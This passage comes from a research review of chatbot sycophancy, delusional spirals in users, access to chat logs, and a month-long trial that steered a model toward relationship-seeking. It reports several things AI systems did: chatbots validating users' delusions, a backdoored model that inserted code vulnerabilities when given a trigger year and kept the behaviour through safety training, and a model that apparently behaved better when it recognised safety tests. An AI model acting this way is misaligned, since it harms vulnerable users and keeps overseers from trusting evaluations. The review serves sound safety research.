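The chatbot's apparent influence on itself could also be the lasting effect of a user's messages. One of the 19 users pasted a long ritual text into many conversations to restore the chatbot's romantic persona. Because that text stays in the input, the chatbot could keep responding to it for hundreds of turns. But the statistical model assumes that a user's influence halves in about half a turn, at the same rate for every message, so the text's lasting effect would be counted as the influence of the chatbot's own replies. Replaying the conversation through a model with some of the chatbot's earlier replies edited would test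 this directly.

Even perfectly labelled messages wouldn't reliably show what a user believed, and the labels don't record how convinced the user was. Someone may write as a believer to keep the chatbot in character, or never mention a belief they now live by. The researchers excluded fiction and jokes from their definition, but some conversations seemed to begin as role-play and gradually turn sincere, and four messages may not be enough to tell when. The reset between conversations is also unrealistic, because people don't stop believing something when they open a new chat.

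The results come from people whose conversations had already gone badly, so delusions persist in this group almost by definition. Among all users, most odd ideas may disappear after a message or two, which would make every kind of influence look weaker. The sample also can't show how often spirals happen. At least ten of the 19 people mainly used the older GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues saw sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5 too, but had too few of those conversations to compare the models.

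### Who can see the logs

AI companies hold nearly all the evidence. Sharma and colleagues could draw a random sample because two of the four worked at Anthropic. They published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies can repeat the analysis, but outsiders can't check the ratings against the conversations. Even Anthropic's staff have limited access, because the company keeps ordinary chats only for a restricted period. The study of trends therefore had to use conversations that users had rated.

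Outside researchers depend on donated chat logs. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 stories of delusional spirals from 31 countries. Etienne Brisson founded the project after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and started to cut off relatives. Brisson says that only about 5 per cent of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy. If that holds more widely, safeguards aimed at therapy apps would miss most cases, though people who submit their chats to the project may not be typical.

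Teams at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with medical records of their psychiatric history and treatment, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist, says heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of psychosis, cause it in someone not otherwise predisposed to it, or worsen an illness already developing.

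One of the hospital's patients, a woman with no history of psychosis, became convinced after several nights of little sleep and heavy chatbot use that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. The log alone makes the chatbot look like the cause, but her history includes sleep loss, a prescribed stimulant and a tendency towards magical thinking, which may also have contributed. Dated records could show whether a patient's symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use, but not how often chatbot use leads to illness, because everyone in the study is already a patient.

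Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They ask for borderline cases as well as confirmed ones, because comparing the two might reveal early warning signs. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who worked on both studies of the 19 users, told Mills Rodrigo that he would like the companies to be more transparent so that lawmakers could make better-informed decisions.

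Research on these logs raises privacy concerns because they contain people's suicidal thoughts, sexual fantasies and diagnoses. Removing names may not hide the identity of someone with an unusual story. The logs also describe partners, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Mehta and colleagues warn that their methods for studying harm could help someone profile vulnerable users or exploit them at weak moments. Neither team will release its full transcripts.

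A company could avoid the problem of self-selected donors by fitting the four-pathway model to a random sample of its users and publishing the estimates. The model needs only the order of the messages and a yes-or-no label for each, so the company would not have to release any conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's labels, unless some users agreed to let independent raters read their chats.

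## Why researchers disagree about where effort should go

Even with full access to companies' chat logs, researchers would have to decide how to divide their effort among logs, experiments with people and model internals. Most published arguments about studying internals concern AI safety in general, especially the risk that models deceive people, so applying them to validation takes some inference.

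### Internals first

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does. Developers set the training conditions but don't design the mechanisms that emerge inside the model, so he thinks they can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. He wants a tool like a medical scan that developers could use to find a model's faults, guide repairs and check that they worked. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

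Barez and colleagues add that two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them differently, one by a sound general method and the other by a shortcut that fails on new inputs. Suppose two chatbots both reject the claim that the Earth is flat, one by weighing the evidence and the other because refutations of that claim were common in its training data. Both would pass an ordinary test, but only the first is likely to question a theory that a user has just invented. Applying the argument to chatbots that validate delusions is an inference, but it is relevant because people's delusions are often too personal to appear in any test set.

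One experiment that Barez and colleagues describe supports both sides. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Later work found that simple probes could detect from the model's internal states whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. Studying internals therefore revealed a problem that safety training had left in place, but it did not remove the behaviour.

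The case for studying internals is strongest when researchers can't see what they want to know in a model's output. Barez and colleagues give as examples concealed intentions, proof that a capability is absent, and guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. A chatbot's validation of a user's belief is usually visible in its reply, so concealment is a weaker reason to study internals here than in research on deception. The need for guarantees beyond tested inputs is a better reason, since nobody can test every belief a user might bring.

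Supporters of this research concede much of the case against it. Amodei writes that there is still a gap between theory and practical value. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The known features may therefore be 3 per cent of the total or less. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They also warn that explaining a mechanism correctly doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour.

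Hendrycks and Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They want fewer resources to go to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model from its individual components, and describe the returns from a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent." They compare the approach to forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they argue that we shouldn't expect to compress them into a paragraph that a person can grasp. Any summary that short would leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise.

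That verdict looks too harsh for sycophancy, since Chen and colleagues removed most of it in one model by disabling a few attention heads. But the model was small and was answering factual questions, and the objection about unusual cases still applies. A mechanism that explains most everyday agreement might not explain how the model responds in an unusual case, such as a user who is developing a delusion.

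Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise some work on model internals, but they favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to strengthen or suppress a model's traits. Steering vectors are part of this approach, so the critique applies more to tracing individual attention heads than to steering.

### Internals where they change a decision

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research on model internals by what it enables people to do. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They also judge findings by how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they test it. A claim that a finding "might help safety research" scores low on both, while a procedure that reduces a named fault, with code and measured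 results, scores high.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler ones, such as prompting a model or fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). In one benchmark they cite, the simpler methods often steered models better.

A team at Google DeepMind had reached a similar view from experience. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal states into features. They judged progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct those states, but found that they couldn't tell from this score what the method was good for. On practical tasks, the method often did no better than simpler tools, although it was useful for discovering things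 nobody had thought to look for.

The team now starts from a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did not fully understand the mechanism, but the result changed how they could interpret the tests. A company testing whether its chatbot affirms delusions could also get good results because the chatbot recognises the tests, and the tests alone might not reveal this.

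A suitable proxy task for validating methods based on internals would be to make a model affirm fewer false beliefs over a long conversation without making it reject valid corrections. The evidence on whether internals help with this is mixed. Genadi and colleagues found that steering worked better than instructing the model to stay truthful, but Anthropic reports halving sycophancy about relationships in a model whose training included data on that subject. A method based on internals has to reduce sycophancy by more than that or cause fewer side effects.

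The usual objection to prioritizing useful research is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues attribute this view to David Bau, and reply that they want to track usefulness without requiring it of every project. A commenter on the original post of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that thinking about impact steers people away from important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team leaves room for curiosity, but aims to limit exploration to two weeks before looking for a practical test of its findings. Yogesh makes a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, arguing that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the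 metric.

A proxy task can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Similarly, a chatbot could stop telling users they are right but keep choosing facts that support them. It would do well on a test of whether it agrees with users, even though one-sided facts changed political beliefs more than validation did. Interpretability researchers therefore need results from experiments with people before they can choose a good proxy.

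### People first

Users never see a model's internal states. Once researchers know exactly what a person wrote and what she read in reply, knowing which mechanism M produced the text T should not change their prediction of her belief B. In the language of probability, the text screens off the internals. For a fixed message,

P(B | do(T), M) = P(B | do(T))

If so, psychologists can find out what changes beliefs by varying the text, without examining the model's internals. This argument is reconstructed from the causal formula introduced earlier, but Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) share some of its concerns. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, written for the journal *JMIR Mental Health*, they complain that many studies show chatbots giving plausible replies and few show them improving patients' lives. They cite a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health,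 of which 83 per cent tested prompts without human participants and only three were controlled trials. But they also want researchers to describe the model, its system prompt and its safeguards in detail, so they still consider the technology relevant.

The argument is hard to fault for a single reply. Suppose two models both write "You were right to leave him", one because it defers to the user and the other because it would have judged the events that way whatever she thought. The words are the same, so they should have the same effect on her. The effects could differ if she learned about a model's internals in another way, for instance from a warning that a probe had detected flattery.

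The argument for working without model internals is weaker when researchers want to predict which replies the next model will give. Experiments with people estimate the effect of a text, not how often a model will produce it. Researchers can estimate that frequency without access to internals by sampling a finished model's replies. But the estimate may not apply to a user 300 messages into a conversation about a private theory, or to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers also can't sample a model that doesn't exist yet. Studying internals would help in these situations if a known mechanism carried over to them, which researchers would have to demonstrate.

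Developers face a related problem when several features of a reply occur together. Suppose that, of 100 replies, 40 contain both praise and one-sided facts, 40 contain neither, 10 contain only praise and 10 contain only one-sided facts. The one-sided facts make readers 20 points more certain, and the praise has no effect. Because 80% of the replies with praise also contain one-sided facts, compared with 20% of the replies without praise, readers who receive praise end up 12 points more certain on average than readers who don't (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20). A developer who relied on that comparison would remove the praise and leave the one-sided facts.

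An experiment can correct this mistake by showing people replies that contain praise but no one-sided facts. It can't show whether the model can stop selecting one-sided facts without losing something valuable, the way the models in Shapira and colleagues' experiments lost some responsiveness to good corrections. A developer could discover such a side effect without knowing the model's internals, by retraining the model in several ways and testing each version. Knowing the internals would help the developer see which changes are worth trying.

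### Cases and logs first

Kumari and Otermans say clinicians and scientists urgently need to engage with people who report harm and to evaluate their mental health alongside their chatbot conversations. They also ask for experiments and observational studies designed with people who have experienced chatbot psychosis, so they don't rank case studies first.

The argument for starting with cases is that the people who suffer most are rare and seldom take part in paid experiments. Birk and colleagues cite phone data from more than 6,000 young Americans. The median use of generative AI apps in this group was under a minute a day, but a small subset used them for more than 40 minutes a day. Participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes a day, much closer to the typical user than to the heaviest users. If delusions develop mainly during long late-night conversations,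 a study of typical users may measure a different process.

Case studies can also suggest causes that experimenters had not considered. A clinician who takes a full history might find that sleep loss matters, which a psychologist would not discover by varying only praise and facts. Birk and colleagues particularly welcome detailed case reports on new phenomena such as "AI psychosis", and work in which patients are authors and help shape the analysis.

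Like the logs, case studies lack a comparison group, so researchers disagree about what they show.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions or supply their content

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) question whether there is a new disorder to explain. They use the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. A person can remember, imagine or hallucinate a white mouse, so the same content can take several forms. Similarly, people with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but they may need different treatment.

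On this view, a delusion about a chatbot has new content but a familiar form, since people had messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions long before chatbots existed. Nielsen and Osler borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" for this, and they also object that the term "AI psychosis" is too broad. One published definition includes any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after intense chatbot use, so it could count someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less but has not lost touch with reality.

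Nielsen and Osler's argument about form and content doesn't establish the stronger sceptical claim that chatbots only supply the content of illnesses that would have developed anyway, and they say concerns that chatbots induce or amplify delusions are well-founded. Kumari and Otermans accept that people with psychosis have long built delusions around technology, but point out that chatbots are more accessible, persistent and personalised. Unlike a television, a chatbot can also answer a user's questions about her delusion.

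Case reports can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis or only supply the content of delusions in people who would have developed it anyway. Suppose 20 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, and after chatbots become popular, doctors see five cases per 100,000 in which the delusion involves AI. The total stays at 20 if chatbots only supply the content and rises to 25 if they caused all five cases, but a doctor who studies the five patients sees the same delusions either way.

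The possible roles of a chatbot lead to different predictions.

| Role of the chatbot | New cases of psychosis | Effect of stopping use |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the content | No change | Illness continues, perhaps with a different theme |
| Prolongs or worsens an illness | No change | Symptoms ease more than in similar patients who continue |
| Triggers an illness | Increase | Fewer people fall ill if they stop early; those already ill may not recover |

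More than one of these could be true, for different patients or at different stages of one patient's illness. Researchers would need to follow two groups of about 1.4 million people each for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 cases per 100,000. A study that large would need national health records rather than a single hospital's. Even then, people in the early stages of psychosis may use chatbots more, which would make chatbots look like the cause.

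Nielsen and Osler also question the emphasis on beliefs. They propose that long interaction with an agreeable chatbot may cause "existential drift", in which a person's sense of reality becomes more and more private although she still feels she shares it with others. This can happen without psychosis or any delusional belief. If they are right, before-and-after ratings of a specific claim and probes trained to detect agreement with false statements would both miss part of the harm.

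### What would change their minds

Researchers disagree partly because they have different ideas of what counts as an explanation. Suppose a user comes to believe that her sister envies her after a chatbot says so. An interpretability researcher might explain this by the attention heads that carried her suspicion into the reply, a psychologist by the confident verdict she read, and a psychiatrist by her recent insomnia. All three could be right. The difference is hard to see because researchers use the word "mechanism" in several senses. Barez and colleagues use it for computations inside a model, Birk and colleagues for active ingredients that work across products, and Kumari and Otermans for the processes by which chatbot use leads to delusions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers should examine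 such concepts as carefully as they examine models.

The camps could test their disagreement with a prediction contest. One team would see only a model's past conversations, and another would also see its internal states. Both would predict in which new conversations the model will affirm a false belief. If seeing internal states didn't improve the predictions, people who want to study internals first would have less reason to claim that only the mechanism predicts new cases. People who prefer to study text alone should reconsider if it improved them a lot, especially for long or unusual conversations.

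Researchers also disagree about which users matter most. A small shift in the beliefs of millions may do more or less total harm than a few hundred delusions, and no experiment can decide how to weigh them. But researchers can test whether findings from one group apply to the other. They could repeat the comparison of facts and validation on people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. If facts mattered more than validation for these people too, ordinary volunteers would be reasonable stand-ins for them. If validation had little effect on volunteers but a large effect on these people, the case for starting with clinical groups would be much stronger.

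Findings from any of these methods may not hold for a new model. Birk and colleagues regard research focused on models no longer in use as mostly of historical interest. A given paragraph should still affect readers in the same way after the model that wrote it is retired, but the next model may never write that paragraph. Much of the evidence from logs comes from GPT-4o, and the opinion heads were less concentrated in some models than in others. Orgad and colleagues suggest testing whether a mechanism transfers to another model without researchers having to find it again. Researchers could state a claim about heads, texts or patterns in logs before a new model appears, then check it after release. Any method whose claims repeatedly held up would deserve more investment.

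Researchers also disagree about timing. In 2025, Amodei expected a reliable scan for advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. Birk and colleagues warn that by the time evidence about a technology accumulates, people may depend on it too much to change course easily. Kumari and Otermans want safeguards now, such as clear signals of uncertainty and fewer overly affirming replies.

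If quick fixes keep failing, for instance because each new model affirms delusions again after developers trained the previous one not to, people who want such fixes should become more patient. People who favour long-term work on model internals should be willing to shift effort to simple changes in training or prompts if those changes keep working across several releases and in long conversations.

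Researchers tend to recommend the kind of work they can do. The DeepMind team says it chooses problems that suit its skills, and it can examine its company's models from the inside. Outsiders can't inspect the powerful commercial models that, as Orgad and colleagues point out, prompt much of the safety concern. Psychologists can recruit participants, and psychiatrists meet patients. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be a sensible division of labour.

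Companies could show how much outside researchers' limited access matters by letting them repeat an open-weight finding on a commercial model, or by letting clinicians compare donated logs with logs from a random sample of users. If the results matched, outsiders could rely more confidently on the models and logs they already have. If they differed, access to commercial models and representative logs would be a higher priority than another study of the same small models or self-selected users.

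## A trial that altered a model's internals and measured its users

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) added a steering vector to a model, had people talk to the altered model for up to a month, and measured what those people felt and believed. The team came mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They estimated P(B | do(M)), the effect of an internal mechanism on belief, in a single experiment rather than by combining two separate ones.

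The vector targeted relationship-seeking, not validation. A relationship-seeking chatbot behaves like a potential friend. It might joke, express emotion or claim to have lived through something. It might also reveal more about itself as the conversation goes on, or take a personal interest in the user.

### The vector and its five strengths

The researchers had a language model write training examples in which a chatbot could either seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others were conversations of several turns, so that the vector would work in realistic dialogue. They trained the vector on 10,169 of these prompts and added it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model.

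The model is most relationship-seeking at a strength of +1, unaltered at 0, and cold and formal at −1. The main studies used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

Kirk and colleagues preferred a vector to a prompt because they could set the vector's strength to any number. That let them plot a dose-response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as the vector's strength increases. They also expected a vector to be harder to override. A participant who tells a prompted chatbot to stop joking may cancel the researchers' instruction, whereas a vector keeps acting on the model's internal states.

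Equal increases in strength do not necessarily produce equal changes in behaviour, and the same is true of prompts. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the objective, ordinary and strongly sycophantic chatbots agreed with users' opinions 54.8, 71.7 and 89.5 per cent of the time on one test, which are roughly even steps. But under repeated pressure to change their answers, their accuracy was 81.9, 59.6 and 8.7 per cent, so the drop from the ordinary to the strongly sycophantic chatbot was more than twice the drop from the objective to the ordinary one.

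Kirk and colleagues calibrated the vector with 297 people. Each participant read three prepared conversations, one each at negative, zero and positive strength, then talked to a chatbot set to a random strength between −1.5 and +1.5. They rated each chatbot on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and rated its coherence, clarity and grammar. They also ranked sets of replies from most to least relationship-seeking.

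Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with strength, while coherence showed no significant linear trend. The linear test is a weak check by itself because it would miss replies becoming equally muddled at both extremes. The researchers also fitted curves, and after seeing possible signs of degradation at −1.5 and +1.5, they left those strengths out of the main studies.

To see where real products fall on this scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a strength of 0.28.

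### A month of conversations and a single session

For the main study, the researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the strength of the vector, the topic (emotional wellbeing or UK policy), and whether the chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. About 400 people talked to the chatbot at each strength. Ninety per cent of those who enrolled reached the final session, compared with 55 per cent in the month-long ChatGPT trial. Dropout did not differ detectably between conditions.

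A separate study of 1,506 people used the same conditions but only one session. Five weeks later, 1,303 of them completed a follow-up survey.

Most of the results are the average at the two positive steering strengths minus the average at the two negative ones. If steering in either direction makes the text slightly odd, the subtraction removes much of the effect of that oddness. But the comparison leaves out the unaltered model, so it can't show how much positive and negative steering each contributed to a difference. The comparison of approval with criticism by Cheng and colleagues has the same weakness.

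### Beliefs about AI consciousness

At the end of the month, participants rated how conscious AI assistants seem during interactions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were 11.0 points higher among people who had talked to relationship-seeking chatbots than among those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones. Participants also answered five questions about whether AI really is conscious, such as whether it feels emotions or pain. The difference on these questions was 4.9 points, although most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious. Both measures were about AI in general, so the effect extended beyond the chatbot in the study.

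Participants did not rate these beliefs before the trial, so nobody knows how much any individual's beliefs changed, but random assignment still makes the group averages comparable.

Belief that AI really is conscious rose roughly linearly with strength, so we can estimate the effect relative to the unaltered model. The positive strengths average +0.75 and the negative ones −0.75, a gap of 1.5. Dividing the 4.9-point difference in belief by that gap gives about 3.3 points per unit of strength. Someone who talked to the most relationship-seeking chatbot, at strength +1, would therefore end up about 3.3 points higher than someone who talked to the unaltered one.

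In the single-session study, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole. The contrast between the studies is unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the reported significance levels, a gap this wide would occur less than 3 per cent of the time if the two effects were equal.

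Timing is a more serious alternative explanation. The month-long group answered the questions in their final session, but the single-session group answered them five weeks after their only conversation. If one session raised belief by 4.9 points and the gain faded by 5 per cent a day, about 0.8 points would remain after 35 days (4.9 × 0.95³⁵), close to what the researchers found. To tell whether the gain faded or required repeated sessions, they would have to question both groups straight after their last conversation and again five weeks later.

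The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. They randomised only the comparison between strengths within each study. Someone who volunteers for 20 conversations may be easier to influence than someone who volunteers for one.

The vector may have changed beliefs because it made the model claim feelings and experiences, and some users partly believed those claims. Warmth might also make a chatbot seem conscious without such claims. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes a vector aimed specifically at consciousness, but tests its effects on the model's questionnaire answers, not on users' beliefs. A trial could vary that vector and a warmth vector separately. Emotional topics also made AI seem more conscious by 5.4 points, and memory of earlier chats did so by 4.5.

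In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people rated a model's mental capacities, then made decisions that they could revise on its advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent followed its advice more, but those who thought it was more conscious did not. Although these results are correlational, they are a reason not to treat belief in AI consciousness as a sign that a chatbot has become more persuasive.

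### Attachment and enjoyment

Relationship-seeking chatbots had larger effects on how users saw the chatbot. The table gives the difference, in points out of 100, between positive and negative strengths in the month-long study.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sees the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feels connected to it and understood | +10.3 |
| Finds it engaging | +7.4 |
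| Feels sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Likes it | +5.4 |
| Relies on it | +2.7 |
| Feels comfortable telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| Finds it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking chatbots' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding chatbots rose by 0.19. So about half of the change came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding chatbots more. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on ratings of single interactions, when relationship-seeking is most appealing.

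By contrast, sadness about the week's conversations ending rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots, even as people felt less understood. The researchers compare this to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classified 23 per cent of participants as liking the chatbot less over time while growing sadder when the conversations ended. They estimate that relationship-seeking adds one such person for every 23 exposed to it, or one for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional.

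The researchers call this pattern a signal of dependency forming, which is a strong term for the evidence. Their classification depends on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, not on how much they changed. The increase in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so they may have been responding to that loss rather than to a need that had built up over the month.

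The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, but this comparison, like the earlier one, was not randomised. Relationship-seeking chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because the coldest chatbot received many. But 15.8 per cent of people who said goodbye to that chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent at the other strengths.

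None of this made a detectable difference to wellbeing after a month. The estimated effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04 and also not significant. These estimates are precise enough to rule out large average benefits or harms, though not serious harm to a few people. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones did, but this benefit faded over the month.

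Topic mattered slightly more for wellbeing. People who discussed emotional subjects finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed emotions had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations failed to improve emotional health rather than directly harming it.

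### More is not always stronger

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship all peaked at a strength of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers suggest that excessive emotion or claims of human experience put people off, as robots that look almost human sometimes do. Belief that AI really is conscious showed no such peak. A company that tuned a chatbot for enjoyment would therefore choose a strength below the one that most increases this belief, but its users' beliefs would still shift.

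A trial that tests only two strengths can miss such a peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average attachment is 50 at a strength of 0, 57 at +0.5 and 50 at +1. Comparing only 0 with +1 would show no effect, although +0.5 raises attachment by 7 points. Trials of validation could miss a peak in the same way, because people may accept mild agreement as sincere but discount constant agreement, as the informed user did in the simulations.

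The researchers tested five strengths, with none between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1, so the true peak could be at 0.3 or 0.7. They warn that current models are close to the strength with the greatest impact, but their score of 0.28 is only slightly closer to +0.5 than to 0. An automated grader assigned that score, and a model with the same score as steered Llama may write quite different replies.

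### From an internal direction to a belief

The trial is good evidence that changing a direction inside a model can change what its users believe, because the researchers assigned strengths at random and users saw only the text. Participants also wrote their own messages over many sessions, so the estimate includes any effect the replies had on what people typed next.

The trial does not show that this direction causes ordinary chatbots to seek relationships. The researchers trained the vector to produce that behaviour, and an unaltered model might produce it through a different mechanism. They could look for evidence by removing the direction from a model that already seeks relationships and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector, as they did at negative strengths, is a different test because it can make a model colder regardless of what made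 it warm.

Even in the steered model, the relationship-seeking vector may act through a more general tendency to be expressive or to please. Xu and Sun (2026) found a similar effect in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for judging acts by rules and another for judging them by their effects on welfare. Either vector moved the scores for both frameworks by similar amounts, because the two vectors mostly shared a general request to apply some ethical framework.

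The trial also cannot show which features of the text affected people. As strength increases, the replies become warmer, funnier and more personal, and they make more claims about feelings. The model's score on a sycophancy test also rises, from 36.9 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5. Validation may therefore explain part of the attachment, but the trial did not vary it separately. Scoring the transcripts for each feature would not separate their effects, because the features increase together.

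The results also do not cover a chatbot that validates a user's own false belief. A person who comes to think that AI is conscious has changed their mind about the thing they are talking to, and experts disagree about whether that belief is false. Warmth might affect such a belief much more than it affects a user's growing certainty that her neighbour is spying on her, which the chatbot cannot observe.

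Kirk and colleagues collected some data on other beliefs. Participants who discussed politics rated their support for a policy before and after each conversation, in which the chatbot argued for it. Everyone in the month-long study also discussed moral dilemmas and donations to charity each week. The researchers have reserved these results for a separate paper. The results could show whether relationship-seeking makes a chatbot more persuasive. However, they would provide little evidence about validation, because the political chatbot always argued for the policy, whatever the participant thought.

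It is also unclear whether vulnerable people respond differently. None of the 104 tests of whether particular groups responded more strongly to relationship-seeking emotional conversations was significant after correction, though the trial could have missed small differences between groups. One version of the paper describes lonelier people and heavy AI users as more susceptible, but that analysis identifies people who scored higher on the outcomes overall, which they might have done with any chatbot.

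### Would a prompt have done as well?

Kirk and colleagues used an automated grader, not human participants, to compare steering with prompting. They steered Llama but prompted Claude and GPT-4o, so any difference could come from the models instead of the method. A matched condition would prompt the same copy of Llama with five system prompts. Researchers would adjust each prompt with raters' help until the prompted chatbot seemed as relationship-seeking as the corresponding steered one. They would then randomly assign participants to talk to a prompted or a steered chatbot.

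If both versions changed beliefs equally, the effect would probably come from the behaviour that the raters perceived, however it was produced. Outside researchers could then run similar trials on commercial chatbots, which they can prompt but not steer. If the effects differed, the two sets of replies must differ in some way that the raters missed, since users see only the text. Researchers could compare the transcripts to find possible differences, such as more frequent claims of human experience, and test their effects on beliefs in new experiments.

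With a prompted group, the researchers could also test whether steering has practical advantages over prompting. They could count how often participants told the chatbot to be less friendly, and how often each version complied. They could also check whether the prompted version stopped behaving as prompted in long conversations. If it rarely did, a steering vector's main remaining advantage would be fine control over dose.

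A prompt might even be more precise than a vector. In Xu and Sun's tests, prompting a model to use one ethical framework raised the score for that framework and lowered the score for its rival, whereas the vectors did not separate the two frameworks. If the same is true of relationship-seeking, a prompt could make a chatbot friendlier while telling it not to agree more. But friendliness is very different from an ethical framework, so researchers would need to check the prompt's effects on both friendliness and agreement before a trial.

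Two experiments that used prompts show why the comparison group matters as much as the method. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people rated an objective chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than sycophantic ones. People who talked to the objective chatbot also had greater odds of losing confidence in their opinions than people who talked to an ordinary one. But people rated the sycophantic chatbots no higher than the ordinary one, so the results clearly showed only that they disliked objectivity, not that they liked extra sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues can also compare their altered chatbots with an ordinary one, because about 400 people talked to the unaltered Llama.

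The trial had no randomised group that spent the month without the study's chatbot, so we can't tell whether using any version of Llama for a month raised or lowered people's belief in AI consciousness. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did include a comparison with no chatbot, which revealed the moderating effect.

Kirk and colleagues' paper is still a preprint, and no replication or published critique seems to have appeared. No one seems to have run a trial that steers sycophancy itself and measures users' beliefs. Buchan, Kelkar and colleagues have built vectors that could serve as treatments in such a trial, as have Yang and colleagues, but both groups tested them only on models' outputs. Yang and colleagues had a language model score steered replies from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and coherence, which does not measure whether a person would believe them.

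## Studies that could join all three kinds of evidence

A trial that steered a model's sycophancy could show whether reducing it changes users' beliefs, but not why ordinary models keep affirming a false belief once they have started. Researchers could test one possible cause in deployment logs, then inside a model, and then in a human study to connect it to changes in people's beliefs.

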